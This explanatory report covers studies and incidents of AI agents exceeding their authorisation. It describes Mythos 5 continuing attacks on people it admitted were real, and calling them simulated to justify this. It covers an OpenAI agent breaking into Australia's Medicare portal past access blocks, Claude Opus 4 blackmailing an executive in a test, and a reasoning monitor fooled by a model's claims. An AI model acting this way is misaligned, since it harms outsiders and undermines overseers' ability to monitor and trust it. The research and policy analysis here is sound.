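During the attack, Mythos 5 called the people it was deceiving "personas", as if AISI had invented them for the exercise. If an agent attacks someone because it mistakenly believes they are fictional, telling it they are real should stop it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this with Mythos 5 in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*.

They made use of the way agents handle long tasks. A session eventually holds more text than a model can process, so the software has the model summarise its work and continue from the summary. The researchers took a summary from just before the agent submitted the malicious code and changed what it said:

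1. They replaced wording such as "persona" and "sim" with neutral descriptions.
2. They added up to 16 clarifications, which stated or suggested that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the test and that the agent was on the real internet.
3. They let the agent continue for up to 50 turns while another AI model, with no internet access, made up realistic responses to its commands.
4. Separately, they stopped at the same point and asked the model about the maintainer and the scope of the test.

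They ran 25 replays at each of nine levels, from zero to 16 clarifications. A replay counted as a continued attack if the agent harmed the maintainer, tried to, or prepared to.

The clarifications had no effect on Mythos 5's actions. With about four of them, it usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but even with all 16, it continued the attack in every replay.

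A direct prohibition worked much better. When the researchers also added a section to the agent's own summary telling it not to attack, it continued in only 3 of 25 replays. That is still a 12% failure rate, although an agent would normally find such a ban in the user's instructions.

The researchers repeated the experiment with other models, leaving out GPT-6 Astra because it too often suspected that its surroundings were simulated. Six of the seven models in the main comparison frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, never did. The result depends partly on how the researchers asked the question. When they asked simply whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap between what they said and what they did.

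The replays also start after the agent has chosen its victim and written its code, so they measure whether an agent stops, which may be harder than not starting. The October findings, as XenoSpectrum summarises them, are consistent with this, since recognising harm early reduced attacks but agents that had begun one almost never stopped.

### Bad reasons for believing in a simulation

Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real. All 15 supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. If Mythos 5 had weighed the evidence fairly and got it wrong, some of its errors should have supported the opposite conclusion.

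The most common argument, found in 90% of Mythos 5's answers, was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, so its maintainer must be an AI agent planted by the test's designers. Many human programmers keep such a file. About a third of the answers included the argument that an exercise must be solvable, so the designers must control the person Mythos 5 was attacking. This is circular, because it assumes that attacking that person was the intended solution. Another argument, found in 12% of the answers, was that the year 2026 on the computer's clock was a sign of a fake environment, although Anthropic had released the model in June 2026.

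The researchers call this motivated reasoning and think it is aimed at completing the task. Limited ability probably doesn't explain it, because Mythos 5 gave more invalid arguments than less capable models from the same company. Most of this evidence comes from answers to direct questions, but a preliminary look at the reasoning behind those answers found similar patterns.

### Misreading the task, or carrying on regardless

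Anthropic had reached a similar conclusion in September about four incidents of its own, in which Claude models broke into real systems during hacking tests. All four tests came from the same outside partner. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In July, Anthropic had first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. It later withdrew that judgement, writing that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said.

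For three of the incidents, Anthropic reran parts of the sessions with the evidence altered, and the models reacted differently.

Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but wrongly assumed that the company was part of the exercise, because it shared the fictional target's name and was reachable from the exercise network. The model downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. It went ahead much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. This suggests that a mistake about authorisation explains a good deal of its behaviour, although the model almost never checked its assumption.

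An internal research model spent a long time testing whether the internet it had reached was real and wrongly concluded that it was a complete replica. When it realised its mistake, it stopped its attack at once. In most of the reruns, however, the model continued its attack, so it may have stopped the first time by luck.

Mythos 5 behaved much as it did at AISI. It published a malicious package in PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen real systems installed the package, and the model used credentials leaked from one of them to enter a security company's database. Throughout, it wrote that its environment was simulated. When Anthropic strengthened the evidence that the environment was real, the model acknowledged more risk of real harm but still attacked. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

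Anthropic also showed individual pieces of evidence from the session to other copies of Mythos 5, without the task history. These copies were much more likely to conclude that the system was real. The model could evidently interpret the evidence correctly when it was not justifying an attack already under way.

The replays therefore suggest that a simple belief in a simulation does not explain Mythos 5's conduct, because changing the evidence for that belief hardly changed the conduct. They do not establish that the model knew it was harming someone and chose to do so. A model's answer to a researcher's question may not reflect anything that influenced it while it worked, since the question itself directs attention to the harm. In AISI's replays, the models that attacked mentioned possible harm to real people or systems in 11% to 57% of cases, depending on the model. In many of the other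 cases, they may never have considered the harm. Anthropic uses the term "recklessness" for a willingness to pursue a task even when this could do harm, and this description fits without any claim about what the model knew.

Anthropic studied Mythos 5's internal activity and found weak evidence that the model sometimes expressed more confidence that it was in a simulation than its internal state supported. The model was also more willing to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answer. Both findings are consistent with concealment, but neither proves it.

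The cause of the behaviour is also unclear. AISI suspects that training favoured models that reach whatever conclusion lets them finish the task, but it lacks the training data to check. Anthropic, which has the data, found no single cause. Biased reasoning appeared in its reinforcement learning records but did not become more common as training went on. OpenAI, however, found that probing of forbidden systems increased during one of its training runs. The two companies were looking for different behaviours, so both findings can be right.

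### Whether newer models are better

AISI built 100 simulated hacking challenges to find out whether the July incident was a one-off. Each began with a summary of failed attempts and gave the agent a defined target. The researchers recorded how far the agent went towards attacking somebody else, such as the maintainer of an open-source project. The table shows the share of runs in which the model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. For runs in which it did not, the table shows the main reason for holding back found in the model's written reasoning.

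| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
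| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same score, but GPT-5.5 mostly wrote that an attack would not work, while Opus 5.5 mostly wrote that it would be wrong or outside the task. A more skilled model that reasoned like GPT-5.5 might well attack. The score for Opus 4.8 may be too low because the model reasoned at such length that about three quarters of its runs ended early.

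Anthropic and AISI agree that Anthropic's later models did far better than Mythos 5, but they differ on the reason, as XenoSpectrum also notes. Anthropic suggests that better alignment training contributed. There is some support for this in its September assessment, where adding more of this training reduced biased reasoning on a separate test. AISI cannot rule out that the newer models behaved well because they recognised that they were being tested.

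A model that suspects the people and websites around it are simulated may conclude that attacking them is harmless. If it instead suspects that someone is assessing its conduct, it has a reason to behave. Mythos 5 raised the possibility that it was being assessed in only 2% of runs, and the newer Claude models did so much more often. Behaviour had already varied with this suspicion in Anthropic's 2025 study *Agentic Misalignment*, which gave models control of an invented company's email. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed an executive in more than half of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, but in fewer than a tenth of those in which it wrote that this was a test.

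OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of runs that the responses to its commands were fabricated. It was right, so it might have acted differently on the real internet. AISI still counts its attacks as overstepping because they went beyond the instructions even for a simulation. That is fair, because an agent told to attack one system has no permission to attack another, whether or not either is real. Models also sometimes write that they are in a simulation when they are not. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI figure of 0.76% for this in the company's own internal use.

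AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that Astra overstepped more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, while OpenAI wrote that Astra was less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall. AISI measured one kind of behaviour with the filters off and OpenAI summarised many tests, so a model could improve on average and still overstep more often in AISI's tests.

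### Why one test cannot give a general rate

Anthropic replicated the incidents itself, including a hacking exercise that could be solved only by going outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 behaved similarly about 30% of the time, although both had scored 1% or less in AISI's test. Part of this difference is probably because Anthropic's exercise had no permitted solution. The two newer models also took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their environment was simulated.

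Progress on one kind of overstepping may not carry over to another. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on Anthropic's documentation for Claude Mythos Preview, gives failure rates on a test of destructive actions on live production systems: 25.0% for Claude Opus 4.5, 8.2% for Opus 4.6 and 0.8% for Mythos Preview. Opus 4.6 is the model that deleted PocketOS's database. These figures suggest that Anthropic had made its models much less likely to destroy live data, but AISI and Anthropic each found Mythos 5, a later model, the most aggressive of those they compared.

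That last comparison mixes different tasks and safeguards, so it does not show that Mythos 5 would also delete more databases. Hacking tests reward persistence against obstacles, whereas most agents do office work or write software. Järviniemi and colleagues say their results may not extend beyond hacking exercises. Zhang and colleagues tested agents under ordinary work pressures, but a forbidden action was possible in every one of their tasks, which is not true of many real tasks.

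### Counting incidents

Collections of reported incidents cover a wider range of uses than laboratory tests. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) classifies 1,901 AI incidents by whether they arose from intended use or misuse. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, has counted 698 cases. Cyera has counted 188, but it sells security products and so has a commercial interest in the problem.

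None of these numbers is a rate, because the collections do not record how many tasks agents carried out in total. If reported incidents doubled in a year while the number of tasks tripled, agents would seem more dangerous even though the risk per task had fallen by a third.

Publicity also affects which cases get counted. No database would contain the gym waiting list case if Andrew Bird had not written about his booking agent. Databases therefore probably underrepresent small harms to strangers, while spectacular accidents at technology companies are easy to find.

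Both the OECD's incident monitor and the AI Incident Database have entries for the gym booking and for PocketOS, so adding their totals would count each event twice. Even a single investigator's count depends on the unit chosen. AISI's accident in July can be counted as one incident, 10 runs or 19 actions, and AISI describes the 19 as a count, not a rate, according to Red Sky Alliance, a security organisation.

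Sorting incidents into intended use and misuse introduces further errors. The OECD's entry for the gym case, for example, wrongly labels it as misuse. A collection with many such entries will underestimate how much harm occurs without misuse.

Searching complete logs doesn't depend on incidents being publicised. After its July incident, AISI scanned about 40,000 transcripts of past tests for similar behaviour, iTnews reports. Anthropic first searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests and found three incidents, but this search missed a set of transcripts with internet access, which contained a fourth. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts from training and testing for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged. This second search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

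Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is about one in 120 million, but that rate is a poor measure of the danger of an agent that can reach the outside world. Most of the transcripts showed no sign of internet access in the first scan, and the search covered only cases at least as severe as those already known. A more useful rate would be how often agents overstepped when they had the opportunity. In AISI's test, every agent had the opportunity and 8% of runs went out of scope, but the test combined open internet access, disabled filters and a task that was sometimes impossible.

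The results of a log search also depend on the monitor used to read the logs. Anthropic tested new monitors that review a model's written reasoning afterwards. They would have caught two of the three incidents it studied in depth but missed Mythos 5's malicious package, because the monitor accepted the model's argument that its environment was simulated. A count based on what agents write about their own actions could therefore leave out some of the worst cases. Monitors that check actions as they happen caught such behaviour reliably.

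## The Medicare portal incident and Australia's planned law

After the intrusion at Hugging Face, OpenAI searched the records of its earlier training and testing for similar behaviour. In August 2026 it found that one of its agents had broken into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service in June. This Australian government portal provides figures on Medicare, the country's universal health insurance scheme. Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, learned of the intrusion from an email OpenAI sent in September. The direct harm was slight, but the government ordered a review and now plans a law on the safety of advanced AI.

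### What the agent did

The agent ran on an internal test model that lacked the safety measures in OpenAI's public products. *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that its task was to find out how much the government spends per person on skin medicines in the state of Victoria. The agent could not find the figures, so it tried to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a health statistics agency. When that failed, it turned to the Medicare portal. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that the intrusion happened between 4am and 5am on 19 June in eastern Australia. It was still 18 June in the United States, so both dates appear in press reports.

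The portal's public page for requesting statistics should treat anything a visitor enters as a request for figures. According to OpenAI's email, the agent found a way to make the server carry out instructions sent through that page, without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. The AI Incident Database's *Services Australia* page adds that the agent had bypassed repeated access blocks.

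Accounts differ on whether the agent also took credentials. OpenAI wrote in the email that it had found no evidence that it did. Stanciuc, reporting on the company's later public apology, writes that the agent stole login credentials as well as the internal files. If so, OpenAI understated the problem in its email, because an agency has to replace stolen credentials even after fixing the flaw that exposed them.

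The government found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, which were held in systems separate from the statistics portal, according to Stone (2026) in *When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup*.

In the Medicare portal incident, the agent overstepped without anyone misusing it. The case is in one respect a clearer example than the Hugging Face intrusion, because the agent had an ordinary research question and could have answered that the figures were unavailable. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI had told its agents to hack something, although not Hugging Face. The Medicare agent behaved more like the OpenAI agent that tried to break out of its sandbox while filling in a spreadsheet. The missing safeguards still make the incident weak evidence about the agents OpenAI sells.

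### From the intrusion to the Prime Minister's office

On 23 November Katy Gallagher, the Minister for Government Services, released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages to parliament. The table combines Information Age's timeline from those documents with dates from Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), which draws on reporting by the Guardian. All dates are in Australian time.

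| Date | Event | Days since the intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the intrusion by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the flaw, and the agency tells the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) | 88 |
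| About 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and the National Cyber Security Coordinator learn of the intrusion | 92 |
| 22 September | Services Australia first contacts OpenAI for details | 95 |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese makes the intrusion public | 97 |

OpenAI took about 54 days to find the intrusion and another 29 to report it to the government. Stone and others give the total as 84 days, which is a day too long because they count from the American date of the intrusion to the Australian date of the email.

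Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, explained the second delay to a parliamentary committee on 6 October. He said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, but had since learned that it was better to notify people with partial information. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that he also agreed that the intrusion might have gone undiscovered without OpenAI's email.

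OpenAI sent that email at 2.42am to an inbox where members of the public can report security flaws. Staff checked the inbox once a day and saw the message almost 36 hours later. The email did describe a security flaw, but it also reported that OpenAI's own software had broken into a government server, and the company had better ways to report that. Stone notes that OpenAI had roughly 75 employees in Australia and a lobbying firm in regular contact with ministers' offices. "They know our phone numbers; it's mad that they didn't use them," a senior government figure told him. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, before the email arrived. Marles has said he does not know what Altman knew at the time.

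The government then took nine days to tell the Prime Minister's office. Services Australia's security team began checking the flaw after the weekend, on Monday 14 September, and confirmed it the next day. OpenAI had offered in its email to brief the agency and provide evidence, but the agency did not get in touch until a week after confirming the flaw. By the end, according to the released messages, government staff were worried that OpenAI would announce the intrusion before they were ready.

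OpenAI was responsible for about nine-tenths of the 92 days it took for the Prime Minister's office to learn of the incident. The government's nine days matter because that would have been a long time for senior officials not to know if an agent had still been active on the server.

### What else OpenAI's search found

OpenAI apologised on 28 September in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). According to Stanciuc, the company named three other Australian bodies whose websites its models had accessed without permission in June:

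- At the New South Wales Bureau of Crime Statistics and Research, a model found login credentials embedded in a public crime map and used them to retrieve system settings and logs.
- At the Victorian Department of Health, agents found a key that someone had left exposed and used it to download survey totals.
- At the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, agents tried to get around access controls, but what they downloaded appears to have been public already.

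OpenAI said the agents had taken no records about individual patients or crimes. It notified the Victorian department on 10 September, the crime bureau on 18 September and the institute on 24 September, the day the Medicare intrusion became public in Australia.

On 29 September OpenAI discovered that agents had also accessed non-public historical bushfire data through a New South Wales government website. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Agent Review Costs Over $500K a Day* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the state government and ASD after a 48-hour review, and counts this as the sixth Australian government site the company had notified. OpenAI had taken 29 days to give notice of the Medicare incident, although it was under intense public pressure by the time it discovered the bushfire data access.

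The search extended well beyond Australia. OpenAI told the parliamentary committee it had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of security incidents involving its agents. Stone also cites press reports of attempts against US government sites. The number of notices is a poor measure of harm because a notice does not mean that an agent got in or took anything private, as the health institute's case shows.

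In early October, OpenAI was still searching about 50 petabytes of records, using its own AI models and around 7,000 dedicated processors at a cost of more than US$500,000 a day. Few companies could afford that, and a small deployer that keeps few logs would not have comparable records to search. Anthropic told the same committee that it had looked for cases of its models accessing Australian government systems without authorisation and found none.

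Several of the Australian intrusions relied on keys or passwords that somebody had left in public view. Kwon called the Medicare intrusion "not super-sophisticated" and suggested that Australian organisations spend more on protecting their websites. This is sensible advice for the agencies, since a criminal could have used the same weaknesses, but it does not excuse the agents, which had no right to use a password just because it was exposed.

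### The rapid review

The government commissioned a rapid review on 24 September. The *Terms of Reference*, issued by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C), asked whether existing laws, procedures and information-sharing arrangements were adequate for a cyber incident involving AI. The government published the review's 18 recommendations on 10 November and accepted all of them. It initially withheld the full report, and Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons. PM&C later published the report.

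PM&C found that OpenAI had been constructive since its first email, but that the timing and method of that disclosure were inadequate. It also criticised the government's procedures for focusing on attacks, and found that officials did not consider the incident's wider implications early on because they were unsure whether it was new.

The released documents support that finding. Services Australia's staff checked that the flaw was real, began fixing it and investigated further. Those are the right steps when a stranger reports a flaw, but they do not lead staff to ask why an American company's software attacked a government server, or whether it attacked others. Both questions mattered because agents had entered several other government sites in the same month. A procedure for finding an attacker's motive would not have helped much either, because nobody had a motive for the attack.

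Services Australia and ASD helped with the review of their own work. This is some reason for caution about its reassuring findings, such as the one Marles reported, that Australia's cyber protections were very good. The criticism of government procedures is more credible because it was unflattering to the agencies involved.

The recommendations that bear most directly on AI companies ask the government to:

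- exchange more information with the leading developers, including through staff secondments;
- encourage those developers to set up research, training and safety work in Australia, which would give the government more leverage over them;
- consider mandatory, time-limited reporting of AI safety incidents, including misaligned behaviour and intrusions by agents;
- consider changes to the criminal law, including a new "failure to prevent" offence.

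The second recommendation could help or hinder enforcement. A company with staff and equipment in Australia is easier to penalise, but a government that has courted its investment may be less willing to penalise it.

PM&C also advised agencies to replace outdated technology and limit the number of internet-facing systems. Unlike new duties for AI companies, these measures would protect against any intruder.

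### What a reporting duty could achieve

The review left open what companies would have to report, to whom, and how quickly. OpenAI and Anthropic told the parliamentary committee that they would welcome mandatory reporting.

If a rule had required OpenAI to notify a named government contact within three days of discovering the intrusion, and if OpenAI discovered it on 12 August, the government would have known by 15 August. That is almost four weeks before the email, but still 57 days after the intrusion. As with the rule for driverless-car crashes, the deadline would start only at discovery, which might even discourage companies from looking. To shorten the delay before discovery, the law would also have to require companies to monitor their agents or search their logs promptly.

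A named contact could also have saved time within the government. An official responsible for receiving reports about AI would have been more likely to recognise the email's importance than a team sorting tip-offs from the public, and could have told the other agencies the same day.

Deciding which incidents to report is harder. If the rule covered only successful intrusions, a company could stay silent about an agent that tried to get around a website's controls and failed, as happened at the health institute. Requiring reports of all misaligned behaviour might send regulators so many cases of minor cheating in training that they missed the serious ones. A possible compromise is to require companies to report immediately when an agent affects or tries to enter an outsider's system, and to summarise everything else periodically. Those summaries might have included OpenAI's discovery in late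 May, about three weeks before the Medicare intrusion, that agents were reaching the internet without permission.

### The proposed "failure to prevent" offence

Laws against computer intrusion are usually aimed at people who intend to gain access, but nobody at OpenAI meant to enter the Medicare portal. Several Australian AI experts called for the company to be prosecuted, and in October the government was still considering whether the intrusion had broken the law. When a reporter asked on 10 November whether OpenAI had avoided charges because it had not technically broken the law, Albanese did not answer directly.

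Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) quotes the review's description of the proposed offence, which a company would commit if it was responsible for developing an AI model that engaged in harmful conduct and had failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the harm. On this wording, a prosecutor would not need to prove that anyone at the company wanted or knew about the harm. Tony Burke, the minister for home affairs and cyber security, said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded".

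In a case like the Medicare intrusion, the main dispute would probably be about what steps were reasonable. A prosecutor could point out that OpenAI ran a model without its usual safeguards and took almost eight weeks to notice the intrusion. Stone also cites a New York Times report that OpenAI employees had warned, months before the Hugging Face intrusion, that the company was not monitoring tests well enough. OpenAI could reply that the task was harmless and that it had no particular reason to expect an attack on a statistics website. They might also disagree about whether reading configuration files and leaving a test file on a server is harmful enough to count.

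The offence would fit other cases less well because it applies to the company that develops the model. In the gym case, a prosecutor would have to show what Anthropic, the model's developer, should have done to prevent one cancellation. The offence would not cover Andrew Bird, who had set up the agent.

The review also suggested criminal penalties for the worst breaches of regulatory duties. These would be easier to apply because a court would have to decide whether a company had concealed an incident or refused an inspection, not what caused an agent's behaviour. Cruise's criminal fine was similar in that it punished a false report.

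### The law planned for 2027

On the day it published the recommendations, the government also announced a law with a new AI safety regulator. It would cover "frontier AI companies", which the government defines as developers of the most technologically advanced models, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026). As Stanciuc (2026), in *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach*, and White, in *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*, describe the plan, these companies would have to:

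- assess and manage serious risks from their models;
- maintain security controls throughout development and deployment;
- notify the government quickly of incidents;
- let independent experts test their models;
- publish their safety and security plans.

The Australian AI Safety Institute, part of the industry department, would carry out the independent tests. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the government would find people with the skills to run them. The question is serious because the UK institute with the same role lost control of agents during its own tests in July.

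The government has committed itself to some parts of this plan more firmly than to others.

| Measure | Position after the November announcement |
|---|---|
| A regulator for frontier AI companies | Government policy, but parliament has yet to pass the law that would create it |
| Safety and security duties | Government policy, with the detailed wording still to come |
| Mandatory incident reporting | Government policy, with no settled deadline or threshold |
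| Financial penalties | The government promises "significant" penalties but has given no amounts |
| Criminal penalties for the worst regulatory breaches | The government has agreed to consider them |
| A "failure to prevent" offence | The government has agreed to consider it |

The review asked the government only to consider a duty to report incidents. *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (EconoTimes, 2026) points out that accepting this recommendation did not create the duty. In a separate announcement the same day, however, the government said its law would require companies to report incidents. It did not make the same commitment on the criminal offence.

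The government gave no date for introducing the legislation when it announced the plan. Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Obligations Mandated for Frontier Developers*, expects it in early 2027. Despite the word "Mandated" in that title, no frontier developer yet has any of these duties in Australia.

The planned law fits the Medicare case well because OpenAI had both developed the model and deployed the agent. Most organisations that use agents are not frontier developers. If a hospital deployed an agent built on another organisation's model and the agent deleted another clinic's bookings, the hospital would apparently have no duty under this law to report it. The model's developer might have to report it, but would often not know about the deletion.

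### Whether a minor incident justifies a new law

One objection to the government's plan is that it uses a minor incident to justify wide powers. Albanese himself called the direct implications "minor", and the agent is not known to have taken any patient's data. A human intruder could have used the same flaw, and Services Australia could fix it without a new regulator.

He replied that the incident was still serious, because a similar one elsewhere might have worse consequences. PM&C likewise thought it mattered more for what it revealed about Australia's preparedness than for the immediate damage. His answer is reasonable, because the agent would have behaved the same way if the server had held medical records, and the amount of harm depended a good deal on which website happened to have figures on medicines. OpenAI's later search also found that this was not the only such intrusion.

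However, the evidence supports some of the planned powers better than others. It strongly supports mandatory reporting, since OpenAI waited weeks to tell an agency that might never have found out otherwise. It also supports monitoring and outside testing of models that developers use internally, because this model was never on sale and a rule that applied only when a company released a product would not have covered it.

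The case for a new criminal offence is weaker. The government has not publicly explained whether existing law could have applied to OpenAI, so it is hard to tell how large a gap the offence would fill. It is also unclear whether the threat of prosecution would have prevented an intrusion that nobody at OpenAI noticed for 54 days, although it might have led the company to monitor its agents more closely.

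The companies' support for mandatory reporting is only modest evidence that the burden would be reasonable. OpenAI and Anthropic already have staff who investigate incidents, so a reporting rule would burden them less than it would a smaller developer. OpenAI also had an obvious reason to sound cooperative when it was apologising to the country considering the rule.

### Who pays for the investigation

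Stone makes a different objection, that the people who deal with the consequences of an agent's actions may never have chosen to use one. Even a failed intrusion creates work, because a security team has to check what happened and whether anything else was affected. He asked how much staff time and outside help the Medicare investigation had taken, and what work it had postponed, but nobody could tell him. He concludes that taxpayers may be covering part of the cost of a private company's research, and that claims about the time agents save should take this into account.

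OpenAI has promised Australian governments and businesses credits from a $1 billion fund for cyber defence, and is setting up a taskforce of local experts from outside the company. Before the end of 2026, the taskforce is due to propose better reporting rules and ways to secure government systems. These measures may reduce the cost of future incidents, but the credits do not pay for the hours that Services Australia's staff have already spent. Kwon's advice to invest more in website safeguards may be sensible, but it would add to the costs of organisations whose systems agents enter.

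The planned law would probably shift only part of the burden onto companies. They would have to spend more on prevention and could be fined. But fines normally go to the government, not to whoever cleaned up, and the duties described so far concern safety and disclosure, not compensation. An affected business would still have to bear its own costs or sue.

Faster reporting could increase the work for the agencies that receive the reports. A company that reports within days may know only that an AI agent reached a server, which leaves the agency to find out the rest. If the company waits until it has all the facts, it can tell the agency exactly which files to check. Early notice is still better when an intruder may have taken passwords, because the agency can replace them immediately.

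Stone therefore wants more than a deadline. He points out that companies such as OpenAI hold almost all the evidence about what their agents did, which gives them power over the response and any later argument about liability. In the Medicare case, a copy of the agent's commands would have let Services Australia check for itself whether the agent had taken any credentials. OpenAI offered supporting evidence in its first email, but an affected organisation should not have to depend on such an offer. Handing over the relevant logs would take a developer little effort once it had found the intrusion, and a duty to do so could save the affected organisation days of work.

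## Guidance for organisations that deploy agents

Australia's planned law would bind the companies that develop the most advanced models. A hospital or car rental firm that deploys an agent built on someone else's model mostly has guidance to follow, and ignoring it carries no penalty in itself. Singapore's guidance is among the most detailed.

### Singapore's framework

Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for digital development and information, launched the country's governance framework for AI agents in Davos on 22 January 2026. Her ministry's announcement, MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), calls it the world's first comprehensive guide for enterprises deploying agents. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, wrote the framework and revised it in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. The current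 text, version 1.5 of IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), has four parts.

**Limiting risk in advance.** A company first decides whether a task suits an agent. IMDA tells companies to consider how likely a failure is and how bad it would be. An agent that can only read a database can do less damage than one that can change it, and a wrong meeting time is easier to undo than a signed contract. The company then sets limits, preferably ones that software enforces. Each agent should have its own identity, tied to a person or department responsible for it, and its permissions should expire and not exceed those of the user it acts for.

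Dayos, a company that automates office work, sorts its own IT requests this way. About 60% are simple and reversible, such as password resets, and its agent handles them once the user confirms. For another 30%, such as failed connections between systems, the agent proposes a repair and an engineer must approve it. The agent does not act on the remaining 10%, which include changes to live systems.

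**Human accountability.** Managers, product teams, security staff and users should each know what they are responsible for, and contracts should specify what outside suppliers must do. The company also decides which actions need a person's approval.

**Technical controls.** IMDA recommends testing an agent's whole workflow many times, releasing it gradually and monitoring it afterwards. Testing can reveal that an agent oversteps even when nobody is attacking it. When Google and Singapore's government tested an agent that helped people apply for social assistance, it often included personal details that the application did not need. Its written reasoning sometimes included the assumption that it had to pass on all the information it had.

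**End-user responsibility.** Users should know that they are dealing with an agent, what it can do and whom to contact if it goes wrong. Employees who work with agents also need training. These measures do little for third parties who never learn that an agent was involved.

### What version 1.5 added

In version 1.5, IMDA added a discussion of what can go wrong when several agents interact. For example, one agent may grant refunds to settle complaints quickly while another blocks them to protect revenue. The new version also lists complex systems and agents run by outside suppliers as risk factors, and advises companies to review changes to an agent before making them. Other additions cover how to detect when people approve an agent's actions out of habit, when to prefer enforced limits over prompts, and how to ensure employees can still do the work if the agent fails.

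The new version also includes advice on OpenClaw, the program behind the gym booking. IMDA warns against running it on a device that holds sensitive data, giving a single agent unrestricted access or leaving it unsupervised for long periods.

Most of the other new material is case studies. They make the advice easier to follow, but many come from companies describing their own products, and they mostly cover designs and savings rather than accidents prevented. In one that fits the framework poorly, Stability Solutions, which sells data infrastructure, gives its internal agents access to as much information as possible, although IMDA recommends only the access each task needs.

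### Applying the framework to PocketOS

PocketOS lost its live database when a coding agent used a token it had found in an unrelated file. The table covers each of IMDA's main controls separately, on the assumption that PocketOS had adopted only that one.

| Control | Part of the framework | Effect on the deletion | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assess the task's risk | Bounding risk | Probably none | The task was routine work in a test environment |
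| Grant only minimal, expiring permissions | Bounding risk | Stopped | This works only if the limits also cover the token in the file |
| Give the agent no more permissions than its user | Bounding risk | Probably none | The user may well have had the right to delete the volume |
| Restrict the agent's network access | Bounding risk | Stopped | The agent could not have reached Railway, unless its task required this |
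| Require approval for irreversible actions | Human accountability | Stopped | Software must enforce the rule, and the approver must notice what the request would delete |
| Check suppliers' security features | Human accountability | Possibly stopped | PocketOS might have discovered how much the token allowed |
| Tell the agent to check its plan | Technical controls | Possibly stopped | The agent could ignore the instruction or check badly |
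| Test how the agent responds to errors | Technical controls | Possibly stopped | A test with a faulty credential might have revealed the behaviour |
| Start with low-risk systems | Technical controls | None | The agent was already working in a test environment |
| Alert staff to unusual actions | Technical controls | None | The deletion took about nine seconds |
| Prepare a fallback | Technical controls | Limited | A recent backup outside the volume would have saved most of the data |
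| Train users | End-user responsibility | Probably none | Training helps only if it leads someone to find and remove the token |

The dependable controls in this case are the ones software enforces. The table also shows a weakness in assessing risk by task. PocketOS could have scored the task correctly and still lost its database, because the agent did something outside the task. A better assessment would start with everything the agent could reach, including credentials nobody meant it to use.

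IMDA gives little attention to recovery. It treats reversibility mainly as a factor in judging risk and mentions fallbacks only briefly. A company could therefore follow most of the advice and still store its backups where one command would delete them.

### The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance

The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) wrote *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* with five other agencies: two from the United States and the national cyber security centres of Britain, Canada and New Zealand. One of the American agencies, CISA (2026), announced it on 1 May. The directorate and its partners group the risks under five headings:

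- **Privilege:** an agent has more access than it needs.
- **Design and configuration:** a system checks a permission once, at start-up, and keeps relying on the answer.
- **Behaviour:** an agent misreads its instructions, finds a harmful shortcut or deceives people.
- **Structure:** one agent's error spreads to others that trust its output.
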